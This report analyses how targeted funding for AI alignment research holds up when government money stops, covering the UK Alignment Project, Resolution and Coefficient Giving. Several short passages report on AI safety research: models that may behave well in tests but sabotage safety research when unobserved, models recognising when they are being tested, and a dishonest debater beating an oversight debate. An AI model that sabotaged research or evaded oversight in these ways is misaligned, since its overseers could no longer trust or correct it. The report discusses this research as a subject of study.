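The topic shrank because the technology around it had changed, which is also the reason ARIA gave for dropping part of Safeguarded AI. Politics had little to do with it. The ministry funded the work for ten years, as promised, and then paid for a follow-on project.

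### Why some topics lasted

Trained people can keep a research topic alive after its government money stops, but only if somebody wants to employ them to work on it. In 1998 only a handful of laboratories in the world could isolate and maintain human embryonic stem cells, and that expertise made them attractive to donors and foreign partners after 2001. Japan had trained people too, but when its project ended, ICOT's researchers could return to their companies, which had little use for logic machines and plenty of other work. Tham and colleagues found that junior staff are the first to go when money is late, so a topic can lose its next generation of researchers while every professor is still in post.

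The evidence that having other funders helps a topic survive is stronger. It includes the only direct measurement in any of these studies, which showed no effect of funding gaps on laboratories with a second grant. Explainable AI and stem cells both had other sources of money within about three years of the change. The Fifth Generation project again fits the pattern less well. The UK's Alvey programme and the US Strategic Computing Initiative both began in 1983, largely because the Japanese project had alarmed their governments, and both had ended within about ten years. Logic programming had several rich funders at once, but they had started funding it for the same reason and lost interest at around the same time. Ethics research on the genome, by contrast, has lasted for more than three decades with one dominant funder, because the law protected its share of the money.

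Users of the results can also help a topic survive, by asking for the work to continue and sometimes paying for it. Patients' groups and biotechnology companies wanted stem cell treatments. Banks and hospitals had reasons to want AI decisions they could explain to customers and regulators. A protected budget seems to be a good substitute for such demand, but few topics have one. The genome ethics programme did, and its grants continued even though critics complained for years that policymakers ignored its findings.

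Shared tools and data are cheap to keep, so they can outlast a programme. They help when they are good and work with what researchers already have. The DARPA programme produced *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research with a bibliography of about 60 pages, which anyone entering the field could use. ICOT released its software free of charge in 1992, but few people outside the field took it up, partly because much of it was written for computers that nobody else owned. In the stem cell case, everyone with a federal grant had to use the same old cell lines, most of which were contaminated.

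The evidence on university teaching is the thinnest. Many computer science departments kept teaching Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, long after the Japanese project ended, so students still learned about the ideas and a few went on to research them. But teaching didn't restore the field to its former size, and American stem cell research recovered too quickly for new courses to have played much part. Teaching a topic probably does little to prevent its collapse but makes a revival easier decades later.

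Of these five factors, the evidence is strongest for a second funder with its own reasons for caring about the topic, followed by trained people. Users, tools and teaching seem to matter mostly because they attract money or people.

### The programmes nobody remembers

All four cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Patashnik pointed out that people believe programmes last forever because they think of the ones that did, such as Social Security, and have never heard of the dull ones that ended. The same bias affects research topics, because a topic that vanished after a single round of grants has no conference, no textbook and no former leader writing its history. Even the Fifth Generation project, the failure among the four, is remembered because it was huge and frightened other governments.

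A fair test would list everything a funder started in a given year and follow each topic, whatever happened to it. Myers's study comes closest, because it included NIH's calls regardless of what came of them. Its result is also the most discouraging, since the effect on the winners fades within five years. The topics themselves may have survived, because the original winners could have returned to their old subjects after newcomers had taken over. But the usual result of a targeted grant is probably closer to Myers's finding than to the success of explainable AI.

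### Do these results apply to alignment grants?

The biggest difference is the length of the grants. The shortest of the four programmes lasted four years, whereas the UK institute advised that the alignment projects it funds directly should last four to six months. Even the NIH grants whose effects faded usually gave scientists several years to learn a new subject.

A six-month grant is too short to train a doctoral student or build the kind of expertise that protected the stem cell laboratories. It can pay an existing team to try an idea, or buy computing time for an experiment. If the team was going to work on alignment anyway, the grant will add little to the topic, and its end will do little harm. Projects that brought in researchers from other fields, such as economists, are more likely to end when the money runs out.

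Private funding may help keep researchers working on alignment when government money stops. Medical researchers who lost their university jobs tended to earn less and publish less, but an alignment researcher who leaves a university may well get a better-paid job at an AI company and continue working on the same problem. However, the company may not publish the results, and may move the researcher to more urgent work.

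The stem cell case is the closest guide to what private money does for a whole field. Private money arrived faster than money from US states and was enough to restore American output within a few years, but it favoured elite universities and people with foreign contacts. If governments stopped paying for alignment research, well-known groups near the large companies and charities would probably be fine, while a new group at a less famous university would have more trouble.

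But the private donors who funded stem cell research were independent of the government whose policy they were working around. Alignment's private funders are less independent of its public ones, since some of them contribute through the Alignment Project. They also resemble one another, and companies that sell similar AI systems may all lose interest in a research topic at once if it stops looking useful for their next models, much as three governments lost interest in logic machines.

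AI changes so quickly that a topic left unfunded for three years may no longer be worth reviving, even if the funder returns. Medicine has mostly avoided this risk. Human embryonic stem cells interested biologists as much in 2004 as in 2001, so researchers who waited three years for money lost time but still had a subject worth studying. In AI, three years is long enough for a method to become obsolete or for a company to solve the problem without outside help.

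The Alignment Project could provide better evidence than any of these cases. In 2028 and again in 2030, researchers could compare the shortlisted teams just above the funding cut-off with those just below it, to see how many in each group still work on alignment and who pays them. The UK institute would have to share the panel's scores with the researchers, and the samples would be small.

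## Which topics backed by alignment funds have other support?

Most of the topics in the Alignment Project's first round probably have another possible source of money, and for many of them that source is Coefficient Giving, the American charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation whose founders include three people from the UK institute. Economics and cognitive science look most likely to struggle if public money stops.

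### A sample of ten awards

The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, according to the AI Security Institute. The table covers ten that the funders or the winners' employers have publicly described. Brooks describes the four Canadian projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two Stanford projects. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has described its own. "Stated interest" means that an organisation has said it wants to work on the subject, without promising anyone money.

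| Award | Subject | Likeliest other payer for the topic | How firm is that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero: Scientist AI | AI design | Canada and Germany | Budgeted money |
| ELLIS Institute: models that notice tests | Testing | The UK institute's own staff | Already working on it |
| Jiang (Alberta): very rare failures | Statistics | Resolution | Stated interest |
| Kong (Alberta): corrective training | Statistics | AI companies | A guess from their interests |
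| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari (Stanford): data on human preferences | Statistics | AI companies | A guess from their interests |
| Van Roy (Stanford): a mathematical model of misalignment | Mathematics | Resolution | Stated interest in related theory |
| Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford): predictable training | Physics | Resolution or AI companies | Stated interest in related theory |
| Kahn (Toronto): simulated physics data | Physics | Resolution | Stated interest in related theory |
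| Jin (Toronto): guarantees for groups of AI agents | Game theory | Resolution | Stated interest |
| Bergemann and Morris (Yale and MIT): mechanism and information design | Economics | Resolution | Stated interest in mechanism design |

Resolution appears in six of the ten rows, and it has only one funder itself.

The sample leans towards well-known institutions, whose researchers are better placed to find other money, so the share of all 60 projects with other support is probably somewhat lower. But the sample may also miss some support, because universities rarely mention a researcher's other grants when they announce a new one. Three of the four Canadians, for example, hold CIFAR chairs, which come with their own research funding.

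Anyone with a few weeks to spare could check all 60:

1. Take the institute's list of awardees and sort the projects by the disciplines in its call for proposals.
2. Look for papers on the same topic that the researchers published before July 2025, when the fund opened, and note which funders they thank.
3. Search for papers, software and datasets from after February 2026 that credit the Alignment Project, and note any other funders.
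4. Search the main charities' and governments' grant databases for later awards to the same people.
5. Repeat the search every year, since a topic may take a while to find a second payer or to disappear.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining comes between a model's general training and its final fine-tuning, and developers can use it to teach the model about good behaviour. The paper also cites OpenAI's own research on the method, so this topic has public, charitable and company support. This is the only paper in this small search that credits the Alignment Project, which isn't surprising so soon after the awards.

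The AI Alignment Foundation, an American non-profit, has a similar mixture of funders. It lists the UK institute, Anthropic and the Amaranth Foundation, but doesn't say which of the institute's schemes funded it.

Some of the government's own grants are long enough to build a team. The Tübingen award, from DSIT, pays for five full-time researchers for two years, even though the institute had advised four to six months for projects it funds directly. The team studies whether models can tell when they are being tested, and plans to release its tests and code openly. If the grant ended early, all five researchers would need new funding for their salaries, but other groups could continue the work with the tools.

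### Three projects and how much they need the money

LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI that is meant to be safe by design. One part tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. The model might then learn that somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, rather than that it is flat. This should also make the model less likely to copy bad behaviour from human writing. Another part proposes hypotheses in ordinary language for a separate verifier to check. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, to reduce its incentive to deceive.

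Scientist AI hardly depends on the Alignment Project. Bengio proposed it before the fund opened, and Canada's C$150 million commitment to LawZero is about 80 times the fund's largest grants. In 2025, Canada's AI safety institute also gave C$100,000 to a project led by Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. The UK government also lists Bengio as a member of the Alignment Project's advisory board. This need not have affected the award, but it shows how small the field is.

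The project by economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, which applies the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI, is more exposed. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They are also studying "memory design", which uses the fact that developers can make an AI system forget. For example, an AI agent could read a confidential report to decide whether to buy it, then forget it if the answer was no, which a human adviser can't credibly promise to do.

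Both economists hold senior chairs, so losing the grant would do them little harm. The topic is at more risk because few economists work on controlling AI systems, and a doctoral student choosing a subject would want to know that it will still be funded in five years.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves like a ball rolling downhill with friction. It eventually stops in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball never loses energy and so keeps moving. A formula from physics gives how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape.

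The project will test the method on larger models, then examine whether predictable training can also be controlled. Training may find a simple but misaligned solution more easily than a complex, aligned one, and the researchers hope to steer it towards the aligned one. An AI company might well pay for the tests on larger models, since a faster or more reliable optimiser would save it money. The work on control has less obvious commercial value and is what makes the project alignment research.

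### From the institute to Resolution

In May 2026, Geoffrey Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK institute for family reasons, and would return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) covered its launch in mid-June under the name Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it became Resolution two weeks after the launch because a friend of his had just started a company called Sequent.

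Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's Alignment Team. Four more came from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution said more researchers from the Alignment Team were joining, but did not say how many. It plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

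According to the same announcement, the Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project. If so, several of the people who ran the fund left about two months before the institute said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Staff departures are therefore a more plausible explanation for the missed round than if only Irving had left, though the institute may have decided against a round earlier for other reasons.

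The agenda that moved is mainly theoretical. One of its central subjects is scalable oversight, using AI to help people supervise systems more capable than humans. In one version, two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will usually win.

Irving told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, how this can fail. When he was at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answer. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say there was probably a flaw somewhere, which didn't persuade the judge. Irving doesn't know of a good solution. AI systems might have the same problem even if they were far more capable than people, because they couldn't check everything either.

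Resolution wants to prove that some forms of oversight make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given long enough training on enough data. It expects to prove this only for simplified models of training, not for real neural networks. It then plans to run small experiments to see how far the results carry over. Its other interests include game theory, estimating very rare events, and the "personas" that models adopt.

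Resolution says that $108 million of the $160 million grant is a base sum and that the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. The conditional part alone is larger than the whole first round of the Alignment Project, which was worth about $36 million. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening to awards.

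Political pressure does not explain this move. Irving called his job at the institute the best he had ever had, thought that friction with the rest of government had decreased, and agreed to stay on as an adviser. People are usually polite when they leave, but Resolution also gave practical reasons for its size. It wants to automate much of its research, which takes a lot of computing power, and it pays well above normal academic and non-profit salaries. A government department would find both difficult. The move shows that a research agenda can leave a public body quickly when a rich funder wants it, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a hostile minister closed that body.

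### What stayed at the institute

The institute kept its research on how today's models behave. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), its staff had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also asked the models to tell test scenarios from records of real use, and the models did little better than guessing. The researchers warned that a model might behave well in such a test and commit sabotage only when confident it would go unnoticed. None of the report's five authors is among Resolution's named founders.

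The tests in this work can catch a model misbehaving now. The agenda that moved concerns the theory of oversight, which might help researchers predict whether a method will still work on a much stronger model. The institute has good reason to keep the tests, since ministers can use the results immediately.

The AI Security Institute also kept its research on control and its contracts with grant winners. In August, its website still offered grantees help from its Alignment Team, so some of the team had presumably stayed, unless the page was out of date. The government still funds some theoretical research through the grants, but the institute may have fewer people who can judge it.

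### How large is the private money?

| Source | Amount | In US dollars, roughly | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn | Over $1bn | Technical AI safety, security and field-building, expected for 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160m | $160m | One organisation, including $52m with conditions |
| UK institute | £60m | $80m | Planned yearly budget before the October increase |
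| Alignment Project | £27m | $36m | First round, all funders |
| Canadian research agreement | C$27m | $20m | November 2024 to March 2029 |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | £5.6m | $7.5m | Part of the £27m |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m | Over $5m | One group of 11 grants |

The Canadian figure comes from the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, and the AI Safety Fund's from the Frontier Model Forum.

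Comparing Coefficient Giving's $1 billion total with the Alignment Project's £27 million would be misleading, because the two don't pay for the same thing. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and $352 million for August 2026 alone, but these figures include security work and training for newcomers. Transformer estimates that technical alignment and oversight received $12 million in 2024, only 7% of that year's total.

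But the change is still very large. The Alignment Project looked large compared with charitable funding when it opened in July 2025. About a year later, Coefficient Giving gave one organisation more than four times the size of the enlarged fund. Coefficient Giving has also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

Company money is harder to measure, because companies do most of their alignment research themselves and don't publish what it costs. Their gifts to outside researchers are small by comparison. Irving argues that company research covers too few approaches, partly because of groupthink and partly because companies concentrate on work that needs their largest models. He has an interest in this view, since Resolution raises money by offering something different, but his argument is still a reason not to assume that companies would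 take over research that governments stopped funding.

### Does private money make a topic independent?

Private money protects alignment research from some political risks. No minister can cancel Resolution's grant or rewrite its remit, and a change of government in London wouldn't affect it. Resolution also wants to be free to warn the public if it finds that alignment is harder than companies think, which a civil servant might struggle to do.

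However, Coefficient Giving depends on very few people. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that most of the $7 billion the charity has given away came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets the charity move fast, but it also means that a change of mind could affect several topics at once, without a vote or a published budget.

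A second funder may not be independent of the first. Coefficient Giving supports Resolution, Redwood Research and work that the Alignment Project also funds, and it helped pay for NSF's safety programme. Several sources of support that appear separate therefore draw on money from the same charity.

New donors could reduce this concentration. Smith quotes an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion for philanthropy, enough to give away nearly $40 billion a year, although only some of it would go to AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects Anthropic's donors to be many separate individuals and has little idea how much they will give. Relying on many donors would be safer than relying on one couple, but much of the new donors' wealth would be in shares of AI companies, so a crash in the industry could shrink their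 donations and the companies' own research budgets at the same time.

Charitable funders also have their own priorities. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and rejects some good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. This might hurt research that needs decades, though there is some evidence against this. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces a group that will study basic questions about how agents reason and trust one another. Resolution took the group on even though the announcement's author believes the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

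Charitable money therefore makes funding more secure for a topic that keeps its public grants. The gain is less clear for the agenda that moved to Resolution, which has far more money than before but gets almost all of it from one source. Resolution is still looking for others.

### Subjects without an obvious second payer

Some gaps in other support were to be expected, because UK AISI deliberately launched the Alignment Project with areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The community's usual donors were presumably less keen on those areas too. UK AISI's Challenge Fund had also asked for research that wouldn't happen without the money, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

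Mathematics no longer looks neglected. Besides Resolution, Coefficient Giving has approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

Statistics should also do fairly well at attracting other support, because the problems are practical. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in ten million uses. A million tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a service with a billion uses a day would see about 100 failures daily. Bei Jiang's project applies standard methods for rare events to this problem. Companies and regulators have reasons to want to know how often such failures happen, and Resolution lists a similar subject among its interests.

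Other support for physics-based work is less certain. Yonatan Kahn wants to use simulated data from particle physics, where researchers know exactly what produced each result, to check whether a model has learned the true causes or just a pattern. That could help anyone who studies how models learn, but it would take several more steps to make a product safer. CIFAR lists the other three Canadian winners as chairs, but not Kahn.

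Cognitive science may have less support from elsewhere. The institute names it as one of the fund's subjects, but Resolution doesn't list it among its areas, even though debate and other kinds of oversight depend on how well people judge arguments. AI companies study their users, but mostly to improve products.

Economics is probably the most exposed topic. Resolution is interested in mechanism design, but none of its named founders is an economist. Coefficient Giving is paying for new programmes on the economics of AI at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, but these are more likely to study growth and jobs than how to control an AI agent. In the US, NSF plans to phase out the office that funds most social science. Resolution has a small budget for passing grants on to outside researchers, which could support a few economists, but it would have to choose them over people working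 in its own areas.
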